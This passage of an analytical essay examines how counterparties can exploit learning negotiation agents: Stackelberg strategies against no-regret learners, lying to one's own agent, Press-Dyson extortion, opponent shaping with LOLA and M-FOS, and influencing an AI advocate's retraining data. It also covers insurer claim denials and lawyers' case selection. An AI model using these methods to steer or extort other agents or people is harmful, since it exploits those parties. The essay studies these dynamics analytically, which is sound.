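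### What a counterparty can secure against any no-regret learner

Q-learning is only one algorithm, but Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove a similar result for a large class of them. A learner's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by repeating its best single action against the same moves by the other side. After T rounds, this is

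max over i of Σₜ [rₜ(i) − rₜ(iₜ)],

where rₜ(i) is the reward that action i would have earned in round t, and iₜ is the action the learner took. A no-regret learner's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round goes to zero. The advocate in the demand game fails this test. If the counterparty went back to demanding 50, the advocate would go on demanding 40 and lose 10 a round indefinitely.

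Deng and colleagues call the other player the optimizer and compare its gains with the Stackelberg value, V. This is the most the optimizer could get per round by announcing a strategy in advance and sticking to it, if the learner then made its best response. Deng and colleagues prove that, for any small ε, the optimizer can get at least (V − ε)T − o(T) over T rounds, where o(T) is a loss that becomes negligible relative to T. The optimizer does not need to know which no-regret algorithm the learner uses. They assume that the learner has no action that some alternative always matches or beats.

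In the proof, the optimizer chooses a strategy against which one response is strictly best for the learner. Any other response adds at least a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can choose it in only a vanishing fraction of rounds. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out that the optimizer only has to repeat this strategy every round.

In the demand game, V is 60 if the advocate can demand only 40 or 50. If it can demand any whole number from 1 to 99, V is 99, because the advocate's best response to a demand for 99 is to demand 1. So a no-regret advocate facing a counterparty that always demands 99 will eventually settle for 1% of the surplus. Having no regret is weak protection because regret is calculated as if the counterparty would have made the same moves whatever the advocate did.

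An advocate that eventually learns to give in may take a very long time to do so if it has little to gain, which favours moderate demands. Suppose its algorithm guarantees a total regret of at most 2,000 over the first 2,000 rounds. If the counterparty demands 60, each failed round adds 40 to the advocate's regret, so at most 50 rounds can fail. If the counterparty demands 99, each failed round adds only 1, so all 2,000 could fail.

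### Getting more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues identify three cases in which the optimizer cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run. The first is a game in which the two payoffs always add up to the same total. The second is a game in which the learner has only two actions, so in the two-option demand game no sequence of demands would beat always asking for 60. The third depends on the learner's algorithm, which must have no swap regret. This means that for each action the learner has used, no other action would have done much better over the rounds in which it chose that action.

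Outside these cases, the optimizer can sometimes do better by changing its behaviour partway through. This works against mean-based learners, which nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. In Deng and colleagues' example, the first number in each cell is the optimizer's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
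|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Middle.

Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Top for the first 500. The learner settles on Left. Middle would have lost 1 in each of these rounds, so its total is −500. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. Left soon looks worse than Right, whose total is zero, so the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn 1 a round, but its total doesn't return to zero until the last round. The optimizer gets 2 a round for most of the second half, an average of about 1 over the whole game. The learner still has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned it much more than zero over all 1,000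 rounds. It does have swap regret, since it would have done much better by playing Middle whenever it played Right.

An insurer might try a version of this with an advocate that relies on all-time averages. It could fight every appeal hard while the advocate was gathering data and then cut its legal budget, knowing that the old defeats would lower the advocate's estimates for years. Giving more weight to recent results would help the advocate against this, but the advocate would also learn faster, which would make it easier to bully.

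The guarantee is weaker when the optimizer faces several learners whose results depend on one another. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimizer gets less than the Stackelberg value. This could matter if several advocates competed for a fixed settlement fund. But if an insurer bargains with each advocate separately, and no advocate's result affects another's, the two-player guarantee applies to each negotiation.

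### Misleading one's own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that a counterparty with its own learning agent can gain by giving that agent false information, without programming it to be stubborn. They study no-regret agents that repeatedly play a game for their users, after each user has told their agent what the possible outcomes are worth.

In one example, two firms with the same production costs use agents to decide how much to make, and the price falls as total output rises. If both firms tell their agents their true costs, each earns the same profit, set here at 100. If one firm tells its agent that its costs are a quarter lower than they are, the agent produces more. The rival's agent learns to produce less, which is its best response. The first firm's true profit rises to 112.5, and the rival's falls to about 56.

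If both firms understand this temptation and each chooses the best lie given the other's, both overproduce and end up worse off, making only 72 each. The outcome is different in a class of games like matching pennies, in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. Either player can gain by lying alone, but Kolumbus and Nisan prove that when both lie as well as they can, they earn the same as if both had been honest. In another of their examples, both players do better than if both had been honest.

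The same could happen in the demand game. An insurer could tell its agent that any share below 60 is worth nothing, and the agent would then hold out for 60 for as long as it had to. The insurer would need to know only that the advocate would adjust, not how the advocate's algorithm worked.

### Why the slower learner can get more

A counterparty that learns slowly enough has much the same effect as a deliberately stubborn one. Suppose the counterparty in the demand game is also a learner, and starts by valuing demanding 60 at 60 and demanding 50 at 50. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result, its estimate for 60 falls to 54 and then 48.6. It gives way after two failed rounds, before the advocate does, and they settle at 50 each. If it moves only a twentieth of the way, its estimate is still 51.4 after three failed rounds. The advocate then gives way, and the counterparty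 gets 60 from then on.

A player can learn slowly because it has little at stake. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) applied this idea to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The standard prediction is that proposers offer almost nothing and responders accept. In experiments, the most common offer is about half, and responders often refuse small offers.

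Gale and colleagues explain the mechanism with a version that has only two offers. A high offer gives each side 2, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either if not. Let x be the share of proposers who make the high offer, and y the share of responders who would accept the low one. If more successful strategies spread in proportion to how much better they do than the average, the shares change over time according to

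dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

High offers spread as long as fewer than two thirds of responders would accept a low one. Responders always learn towards accepting low offers, but they learn more slowly as low offers become rare, because the factor (1 − x) shrinks. Once nearly all proposers make high offers, responders who would refuse a low one rarely receive one, so they have almost no reason to change. Proposers give way first because they lose 3 from a refusal, while responders lose only 1.

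In a fuller version with 40 units to divide and an even spread of starting strategies, offers settled at 9. Gale and colleagues warn against taking the exact number seriously, and the result depends on how often each side makes mistakes in learning. When 1% of proposers and 10% of responders misread the game, offers still settled at 9. When the percentages were reversed, offers fell to 2. Gale and colleagues argue that responders are likely to make more mistakes, since people pay less attention when little is at stake. They also expect offers to fall to the minimum in the very long run, though this might take too long to matter.

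The starting point also strongly affected the outcome. In one set of simulations, proposers ended up offering 1 when all the responders would initially accept 1, and 5 when they all initially insisted on 5.

In a dispute over denials, the insurer could be in the responders' position. If advocates nearly always accept its terms, it loses almost nothing by habitually refusing to offer better ones, so it has little reason to unlearn the habit.

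### The Red King effect

Slow evolution can give a species a similar advantage. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that when two species benefit from cooperating, the slower-evolving one is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. In a related book chapter, they explain that slow evolution limits a species' ability to change its behavior, which allows it to commit to threats. In other settings, biologists often expect the faster-evolving species to do better, as when a parasite adapts to its host before the host can respond. They call this the Red Queen effect.

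*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) sets out the game behind this result. In bargaining terms, each side can insist on the larger share or concede. If only one side insists, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing. If both concede, each gets k. Evolving more slowly than the other side is an advantage if k is greater than 1 and a disadvantage if k is less than 1.

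For example, suppose two parties who both concede share the surplus of 3 equally, so k is 1.5. Insisting is then the better choice only if fewer than a third of the other population insist. If more than a third of each population insist at the start, both start learning to concede, and the faster learners give in first. If fewer than a third of each insist, both start learning to insist, and the faster learners come to insist first. The first situation covers four ninths of the possible starting points and the second covers one ninth, so slowness is more often an advantage. In the remaining four ninths, one side starts so far ahead that speed makes no difference. When k is less than 1, the second situation covers more starting points than the first.

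This result concerns where two populations first settle. Veller and colleagues find that the advantage often disappears or reverses over much longer periods, when rare mutations can move the populations from one outcome to another. Having longer generations, for example, then makes no difference in this game. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) shows that rewards between partners, or differences in their payoffs or numbers, can also turn one effect into the other. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, Veller and colleagues find that faster evolution helps. An advocate might therefore benefit from learning quickly how to answer new wording in denial letters, but learning slowly how much to settle for.

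### Extortion

Bully does badly in the prisoner's dilemma because it never rewards cooperation. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that reward cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile for the other player, while keeping most of the gains. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, these strategies depend only on the previous round, yet they enforce a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs.

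Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An extortioner can start by defecting and then follow these rules:

| What happened in the last round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13, or 69% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/13, or 54% |
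| Both defected | 0 |

This strategy ensures that s − 1 = 3(s′ − 1) in the long run, where s is the extortioner's average payoff and s′ is the other player's. Mutual defection gives each player 1, so the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does. If the other player always defects, both get 1. If it always cooperates, it gets about 1.91 and the extortioner gets about 3.73. A learner that maximizes only its own payoff will therefore learn to cooperate fully, even though a fair partner would have given it 3.

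*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) extends this kind of control to a wider range of repeated games. In negotiations, the equivalent of an extortioner would be an insurer that grants some strong appeals, so that appealing is still worthwhile, but keeps most of the amount in dispute.

People are harder to extort than this theory suggests. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told that it was one. Some faced the strategy above, and others faced a milder extortioner or one of two generous programs, which were not designed to earn more than the participant. Against all four programs, participants would have earned the most money by cooperating fully.

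Both extortioners earned more than the people they played against, but less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner earned 19 cents a round, about half of what it would have earned from a participant who always cooperated. The strongly generous program earned 24 cents. Participants cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortioners and 68% of rounds with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the participants facing an extortioner never cooperated.

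Participants who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the strong extortioner 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues think that a wish for fair outcomes explains these refusals better than a lack of time to learn that cooperation earned more. The generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet cooperation with them rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. More than half of the participants also said that equality had influenced their decisions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses data from an experiment of this kind and also casts doubt on whether selfish learning can fully explain how people adapt. An advocate trained only on its clients' winnings would have no wish for fairness unless its developer added one.

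Extortion works on people in some conditions. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partner. Those who extorted earned an average of 27.1 cents, against 22.1 for those who did not, and their partners earned only 16.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where extorting and giving in were part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. In other games, cooperation broke down when people attempted extortion.

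### Refusing to bend

The extortioner's advantage depends on the other side being the one that adapts. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reverse the roles by fixing the other player's strategy and letting the extortioner adjust how much it demands. They identify several families of "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands.

One of these is a generous strategy, under which the unbending player falls short of 3, the payoff from full cooperation, by twice as much as the extortioner does. If the extortioner insists on χ times the other player's gain, its average payoff is (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1) in the game above. With χ = 3, as in the earlier strategy, it gets 2.2 and the unbending player gets 1.4. With χ = 2, it gets 2.33. Both players' payoffs approach 3 as χ approaches 1, an even split, so an extortioner that wants to earn as much as possible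 will move towards fairness.

While the extortioner insists on χ = 3, the unbending player earns 1.4 a round by holding firm, less than the 1.91 it could earn by cooperating fully. If the extortioner later becomes fair, the unbending player earns 3 a round. Over 300 rounds, holding firm earns more in total than cooperating fully as long as the extortioner becomes fair within about the first 200. If the extortioner never becomes fair, the unbending player would have earned more by cooperating fully.

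Chen and Fu also find that when both sides adapt, unbending players can still bring about fair outcomes, even if they learn quickly, as long as they remain unbending to some degree. But they note that people sometimes give up on punishing an extortioner, especially if they know it is a computer program or if it has an extra incentive to win. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which some players received a bonus of 10 euros for beating their partner. Not counting the bonus, extortionate players earned less than generous players did in a version without one. With the bonus, they earned more, and they did not soften when their partners resisted. An insurer that rewards its staff for keeping payouts low, without charging them for the cost of disputes, might be just as hard to discipline.

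### Agents that learn to shape other learners

In most of these results, a person works out in advance how to exploit the learner. Research on opponent shaping tries to build agents that discover this for themselves. In 2017, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an early method called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). A LOLA agent estimates how its behaviour will change its opponent's next learning step and takes that into account when updating its own strategy. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues introduced M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), which treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a single long game and finds by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest total reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned to extort simple learners.

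In the demand game, an ordinary learner that tried demanding 60 would fail three times in a row and might well give up. An agent that compared whole sequences of 30 rounds would instead find that always demanding 60 earned 1,620, while always demanding 50 earned 1,500. Over 10 rounds the totals would be 420 and 500, so the agent would learn to accept an even split. Whether the agent became stubborn or accommodating could therefore depend on how long it expected to deal with the learner.

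*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures how well an agent steers a learner by its Stackelberg regret, which is the difference between what the agent would have earned by getting the Stackelberg value in every round and what it actually earned. A counterparty that demands 60 in each of 30 rounds has a Stackelberg regret of 180, because it misses out on 60 in each of the three rounds that fail. A counterparty that didn't know how little the advocate would accept could lose much more while finding out.

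The advocate can try to shape the counterparty too. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies a regulator that offers people incentives to choose a more sustainable option and learns what each person is like from their choices. A person can pretend to be a different type to try to get better incentives, but then they have to make the choices that the other type would make. Pretending is worthwhile at a given time if their expected benefit, judged by their true preferences, is higher than if they had acted honestly. Similarly, if an insurer learned what each advocate would settle for, an advocate could turn down acceptable offers to look tougher than it was.

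Unlike most of the learners in these theories, language-model advocates usually learn in occasional training runs rather than after every case. Suppose an advocate plays the demand game with the same counterparty 1,000 times a year, and its developer retrains it each year-end on that year's results. A counterparty that demands 60 throughout the first year loses 50,000. If retraining then makes the advocate settle for 40, the counterparty gains 10,000 a year and breaks even six years after it started. But if it knew that the developer would retrain the advocate right after a three-month pilot, using only the pilot's results, it would lose only 12,500 and break even after a year and a half. The negotiation experiments with language models did not test this kind of manipulation, because their counterparties did not try to influence later training.

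## When does avoiding a stubborn counterparty reward it?

Whether avoiding a stubborn counterparty punishes or rewards it depends mainly on the default outcome, which is what happens if there is no deal. In the demand game, a counterparty that holds out gets nothing until the advocate gives way. Similarly, a seller who insists on 95 for the machine loses a sale if buyers avoid them. But many real counterparties already have the money, so holding out doesn't leave them with nothing. If claimants avoid an insurer that denies valid claims, the insurer keeps what it owes them. The same is true of a debtor who won't repay a loan, or an employer who withholds a worker's last month of pay.

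### The insurer's calculation

Suppose an insurer owes V on a valid claim and denies it anyway. A share a of customers contest such denials. Each contested denial costs the insurer h to handle, plus any penalty f, and in a share w of contested cases it has to pay the claim after all. Denying is cheaper than paying when

V > a(wV + h + f).

Suppose an insurer denies $500 claims, 60% of contested denials are reversed, each contest costs the insurer $40 to handle, and there is no penalty. If every customer contests, a denial costs the insurer $340 on average, which is still $160 less than paying at once. If nobody contests, the insurer saves the full $500. Contesting every case therefore removes about two thirds of the reward for denying. To remove the rest, the reversal rate would have to exceed 92%, or the penalty would have to exceed $160 for each contested denial.

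The insurer partly controls w because it decides the first appeal itself. If it reverses only 10% of denials, it saves $410 per denial, even if every customer appeals. Outside review limits this saving. If customers took every failed appeal to a reviewer who sided with them 60% of the time, and each stage cost the insurer $40, the saving would fall to $104 per denial.

At present the contested share matters more than the reversal rate. Customers appeal fewer than 1% of marketplace denials, and at 1% the insurer in this example saves about $497 of the $500. Real insurers may gain less from denying valid claims, since many of the denials nobody appeals are presumably correct, and customers may be more likely to appeal the wrong ones.

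### Concession and avoidance change places

In the earlier example, an appeal at a 60% reversal rate was worth $240 to the client, so a sensible advocate would accept any settlement above that. The insurer would pay up to $340 to avoid the appeal. The table compares this with the machine sale, where the seller's cost is 60 and an even split means a price of 80.

| What happens | Seller's profit | Insurer's saving on a valid $500 claim |
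|---|---|---|
| The counterparty deals fairly | 20 | $0 |
| It refuses, and the advocate contests | Not possible | $160 |
| It refuses, and the advocate concedes | 35 | $160 to $260 |
| It refuses, and the advocate avoids it | 0 | $500 |

Stubborn sellers and stubborn insurers both benefit when an advocate concedes. If the advocate walks away instead, the seller gets its worst result because it loses the sale, while the insurer gets its best because its denial stands. An advocate that learns to avoid hard bargains could therefore discourage sellers from being stubborn, but the same habit in insurance appeals would give the most stubborn insurers the greatest reward.

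### Where avoidance works as a punishment

Experiments with learning agents show how well avoidance can work on a party with something to lose. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), simple learning programs played the same prisoner's dilemma as the extortioner, except that a lone defector got 4 instead of 5. When paired at random, the programs quickly learned to defect.

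The result changed when each agent could choose its partner after seeing every other agent's last move. The agents first learned to find cooperators and exploit them, and later learned to retaliate. By about 10,000 episodes, 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game, and after 15,000 most games ended in mutual cooperation.

An agent that punished a defector by defecting against it looked like a defector itself, so others were less likely to choose it in the next round. For part of the training, the agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they benefited from the punishment without doing any of it. A client who fights a denial to deter future denials is in the same position as the agents that retaliated.

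In that experiment, an agent could not refuse a partner that chose it. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) let agents learn when to leave as well as how to play. The agents discovered Out-for-Tat, a rule of staying with a partner that cooperates and leaving one that defects. The same rule became dominant in a network of 1,000 agents in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024). In the hardest version of their game, a defector earned 2 from a cooperator, but earned nothing in a round when its partner left and it found no replacement. Some agents learned to stay with any partner, and full cooperation emerged only when agents could change partners quickly enough.

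Avoidance also depends on information. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues let 30 agents remember only what others had done to them. Mutual cooperation occurred in fewer than 20% of games when only the agent that chose its partner updated its view of whom to choose, and in just over 40% when both agents did. Adding one random onlooker to each game raised it above 90%. Most patients, like the agents without onlookers, know only how an insurer has treated them. An AI advocate that pooled its clients' results could act as the onlooker and help them choose an insurer.

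Counterparties also have to differ from one another. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, study a game in which an agent gets b if its partner cooperates and an extra c if it defects itself. They prove that a population ends up defecting if agents always stay with their partners, and also if they always leave. Under Out-for-Tat, with two rounds per episode, agents learn to cooperate more only if

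b × Var > 2c,

where Var is the variance in how often different agents cooperate. If everyone behaves alike, leaving a defector just leads to another one. Since this variance cannot exceed a quarter, b has to be more than eight times c, although longer episodes relax the requirement.

A party that walks away from a stubborn counterparty needs an alternative. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) finds that a small payoff for opting out is enough to produce almost full cooperation, because it gives players a safe income when they leave a defector. A patient who gives up on a denied claim gets no such income and may still owe the bill.

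None of this carries over directly to a denied claim. Anastassacos and colleagues' game would resemble one only if the software paid the avoided agent the 4 that it would have got by exploiting a cooperator, and then avoiding it would not punish it. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the general point that partner choice can benefit either cooperators or defectors, depending partly on the penalties for rejected offers and for not playing.

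### Leaving the insurer instead of the claim

Customers can avoid an insurer in two ways, and the default outcome is different in each. If they drop a claim, the insurer keeps the money. If they cancel the policy, the insurer loses their premiums. Let ℓ be the future profit that the insurer expects to lose because a denial drives customers away. Denying then pays only when

V > a(wV + h + f) + ℓ.

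Suppose the insurer makes $200 a year from an average customer, and one in five customers leaves after a denial when they would otherwise have stayed another five years. Then ℓ is $200. If every customer also contests, a denial costs the insurer $540, so paying the $500 is cheaper. If nobody contests, denying still saves $300. In this example, neither leaving nor contesting is enough alone to make denial unprofitable, but together they are.

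However, ℓ may be close to zero for people whose employer chooses their plan. It could even be negative for someone with an expensive long-term illness, whom an insurer might prefer to lose. An advocate that stops contesting an insurer's denials cannot assume that market competition will make those denials costly to the insurer.

### Doctors who turn patients away

Doctors face a similar choice, and their behaviour is some of the best field evidence on it. In the United States, they usually bill the insurer after treating a patient. If the insurer denies payment, they can resubmit the claim or write off the money. They can also stop accepting that insurer's patients.

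Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024), in *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, tracked the billing for about 90 million visits between 2013 and 2015, including each denial, each resubmission and the final payment. They compared commercial insurers with Medicare, the public scheme for older people, and Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes. Each state runs its own Medicaid programme, often through private insurers.

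| | Medicaid | Medicare | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with at least one item denied at first | 24% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Denied claims that doctors resubmitted | 34% | 62% | 60% |
| Average cost of resubmitting a claim | $14 | $10 | $17 |
| Share of the denied money that remained unpaid | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Doctors' total loss, as a share of revenue | 18% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

The total loss combines money doctors never collected with the cost of trying to collect it. Nobody records that cost directly, so Dunn and colleagues inferred it from doctors' choices. If resubmissions succeed 20% of the time, and a doctor resubmits a $100 claim but not an $80 one, resubmitting must cost between $16 and $20. Their full model also allows for repeated denials and costs that vary with the state, the size of the practice and the reason for the denial.

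These figures give realistic values for the denial condition. Medicaid denials for administrative reasons, such as a missed filing deadline, averaged $54. Doctors resubmitted 39% of them and recovered 58% of the money when they did. A payer that owed the $54 and denied it would pay about $12 on average and keep $42, minus its own handling costs. The denial would lose money only if those costs exceeded $100 per resubmission. But the data do not show which denials were wrong, and Dunn and colleagues did not model the insurers' or states' incentives, so this estimate of what a payer could gain is not evidence that any payer denies claims for this reason.

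Doctors might turn away Medicaid patients for many other reasons, including low fees. To isolate the effect of billing problems, Dunn and colleagues compared each doctor's decisions before and after a move between states, for about 8,000 doctors. When the share of revenue lost to billing problems was one standard deviation (roughly 10 percentage points) higher in the new state, the doctor was 0.8 percentage points less likely to accept Medicaid patients. A one-standard-deviation rise in fees made the doctor 0.6 points more likely to accept them. Doctors showed no sign of shifting toward their future state's pattern before they moved.

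The second comparison used medical groups with clinics in several states, which holds constant a group's management and billing skill. The same increase in billing problems reduced acceptance by 1.5 points within these groups. In the first comparison, doctors who have just moved may take time to learn how the new state pays. In the second, doctors within a group may choose the states they prefer. The result is more convincing because the two methods have different weaknesses but found effects in the same direction.

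The effect is real but small. Among doctors who took Medicare patients, 80% also took Medicaid patients, so most put up with the lost revenue. When a doctor does leave, patients who did nothing to cause the dispute have fewer places to go. Medicaid pays nothing for a visit that does not take place, so the doctor's avoidance may also save the program money.

Denials cost money for a program that wants patients to have access to care, because it has to pay higher fees to keep doctors. Dunn and colleagues estimate that Medicaid could cut its fees by 10% and its denial rate by 20% without losing doctors, which would save about $10 a visit, or $2 billion a year. They add that denials might prevent fraud or wasteful care, but those benefits would have to be worth at least $10 a visit to justify the current rate. If they are worth less, doctors' avoidance already makes denial a bad policy for Medicaid,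 yet states have kept it. States may not notice the cost, because doctors who never signed up don't submit claims.

### Do concessions invite more demands?

The condition for denial describes a counterparty that calculates correctly. Much of the research on whether real counterparties respond to concessions by demanding more concerns kidnapping. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period 1978–2013. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) found that past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings.

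Todd Sandler described the result as "trading one for one" in a university news release, Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016). On this estimate, refusing a ransom spares about one later hostage, usually a stranger to the family that refuses. According to the release, refusing does not keep a country's citizens safe. The United States had more kidnapping victims than any other country in the data after 2001, despite its policy against concessions.

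Other researchers doubt that refusal deters kidnappers much. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a report from the think tank New America, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Refusing did harm hostages, however. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union, but only 25% of those from the United States.

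In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, written for the research organisation RAND, Jenkins (2018) explains why a refusal might have little effect. Kidnappers may not know a government's policy, or may not believe it. The United States has broken its own policy, by secretly selling arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Kidnappers who get no money can still gain publicity, cause a political crisis or use the hostages as shields. In Jenkins's view, catching kidnappers and destroying their groups reduces kidnapping more than refusing to pay them.

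The disagreement may come partly from method. Comparing countries' totals mixes the effect of their policies with how many of their citizens are in dangerous places. Brandt and colleagues instead estimate how kidnappings respond to earlier negotiation successes, which comes closer to testing whether concessions invite demands. But governments do not grant concessions at random, and a lawless period could produce both more successful negotiations and more kidnappings. The evidence favours some effect, though its size is uncertain.

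Kidnapping is an imperfect analogy for a dispute with an insurer. A ransom also pays for weapons and recruits, so it increases a group's ability to kidnap as well as its motive. An insurer doesn't need such funding to deny another claim. But an insurer would learn from concessions much more easily than a kidnapper would, because it deals with the same advocate repeatedly and knows exactly what each settlement cost.

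Kidnappers and insurers differ most in what happens by default after a refusal. A kidnapper gets no ransom, though perhaps some publicity, while an insurer keeps the full amount of the claim if the customer refuses its offer and then does nothing. In the $500 example, a customer who turned down $240 on principle and dropped the case would raise the insurer's saving from $260 to $500. A rule against concessions can therefore deter an insurer only if the advocate goes on to contest the denial.

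## Do human advocates paid by results avoid stubborn opponents?

Contesting a refusal in court usually takes a lawyer, and in the United States most injured people can only afford one who works on contingency. The lawyer pays the costs of the case and is paid only if the client recovers money, typically about a third of it. These lawyers are the closest human parallel to an outcome-trained advocate. They turn away many valid claims that would cost too much to fight, and in the 1990s the insurer Allstate adopted a strategy that made small claims more expensive to pursue. There is less evidence that lawyers avoid particular opponents, and some go to trial partly to build a reputation for doing so.

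### What the fee rewards

Suppose a lawyer will take a share φ of an award J, expects to win with probability p, and must pay costs c, which she gets back only if she wins. If her time is worth t, the case is worth taking when

pφJ > (1 − p)c + t.

With a one-third fee, a 60% chance of winning, costs of $5,000 and time worth $6,000, a lawyer needs a claim of at least $40,000 to break even. If the opponent refuses to settle, and a trial raises her costs to $15,000 and the value of her time to $20,000, her minimum rises to $130,000, although the claim is as strong as before. The client, who pays the fee and costs only after a win, would gain from a trial over anything above $22,500. An insurer that always insists on a trial could therefore keep lawyers away from claims it would probably lose.

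A Texas lawyer interviewed in *Plaintiffs' Lawyers* (Daniels and Martin, 2011) gave an example with smaller numbers. A client has $3,000 in medical bills, and the insurer offers $4,500. After a one-third fee, the client can just pay the bills. Proving the case in court could cost another $3,000, so even if a jury awarded $7,500, the client would be left with only $2,000. The lawyer would earn $1,000 more than by settling, but would have to prepare and try the case.

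Calandrillo (2024) argues that the fee also gives lawyers too much incentive to settle cases that their clients would be better off taking to trial. If a trial would add $9,000 to the recovery on average but take $5,000 worth of the lawyer's time, the lawyer's third of the gain is only $3,000. She would rather settle, leaving her client $6,000 worse off on average. Real lawyers' behaviour is more complicated than this. Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues, in *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort*, found that the type of fee affected several aspects of how lawyers worked, not only the number of hours.

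### Which cases lawyers turn away

Herbert Kritzer surveyed about 500 contingency-fee lawyers in Wisconsin in the 1990s. They accepted an average of 46% of the people who approached them, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Think you know lawyers think again* (1997). The most common reason for refusing was that the person had no basis for a case.

Lawyers in Texas were choosier, signing up an average of 25% of callers in a 2006 survey reported by Daniels and Martin (2018) in *Damage Caps and Access to Justice*. Those who worked mainly on car accidents signed up a third, while those who worked mainly on medical malpractice took fewer than 8% of the cases that came to them. One malpractice specialist said in an interview that his firm had long looked at 300 cases for every one it took, and had recently gone up to 400.

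*Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (Shepherd, 2014) reports a survey of 259 lawyers who represented malpractice victims. About 77% of them rejected more than nine in ten of the cases they screened. Shepherd also asked for the smallest award at which they would take a case, given different chances of winning. The last column shows the median answer multiplied by the chance of winning.

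| Chance of winning | Median smallest award | Expected award |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $250,000 | $237,500 |
| 51% | $500,000 | $255,000 |
| 25% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |

The typical lawyer seems to want an expected award of about $250,000 whatever the odds, which is roughly how Aspirion's more advanced software ranks appeals. But 19% of lawyers said they would never take a case with a 25% chance of winning, however large the award.

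One result in Shepherd's survey counts against the idea that lawyers avoid stubborn opponents. Fewer than 1% of the lawyers said their main reason for rejecting cases was that the case was unlikely to settle. About 39% said the damages were too small, 12% cited complexity and expense, and 48% doubted that there had been malpractice or that it had caused the injury.

Stubborn opponents may still have affected these decisions by raising costs. On average, the lawyers spent about $58,000 on a case that settled and $97,000 on one they won before a jury. At their average fees, a case would have to bring in about $167,000 to cover the cost of settling it, or $270,000 to cover that of winning at trial. A lawyer who rejects a $200,000 claim as too small may therefore be reacting to the likelihood of a trial. But the cases that went to trial may also have been larger and more complicated, so the opponents'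 refusal to settle may not explain the whole difference.

Lawyers could take on more of these cases if they charged more for them. But in Shepherd's survey, the average fee was 35% of a settlement and 36% of a jury award, so a trial barely increased the lawyer's share. Scholars disagree about how competitive this market is. Engstrom and Holland Stergar's *Competition and Contingency Fees* (2026) cites several who call it highly competitive, while their 2024 draft quotes others who see little or no price competition. If the percentage hardly changes, a lawyer whose opponent is expensive to fight has to accept a lower profit or turn the client away.

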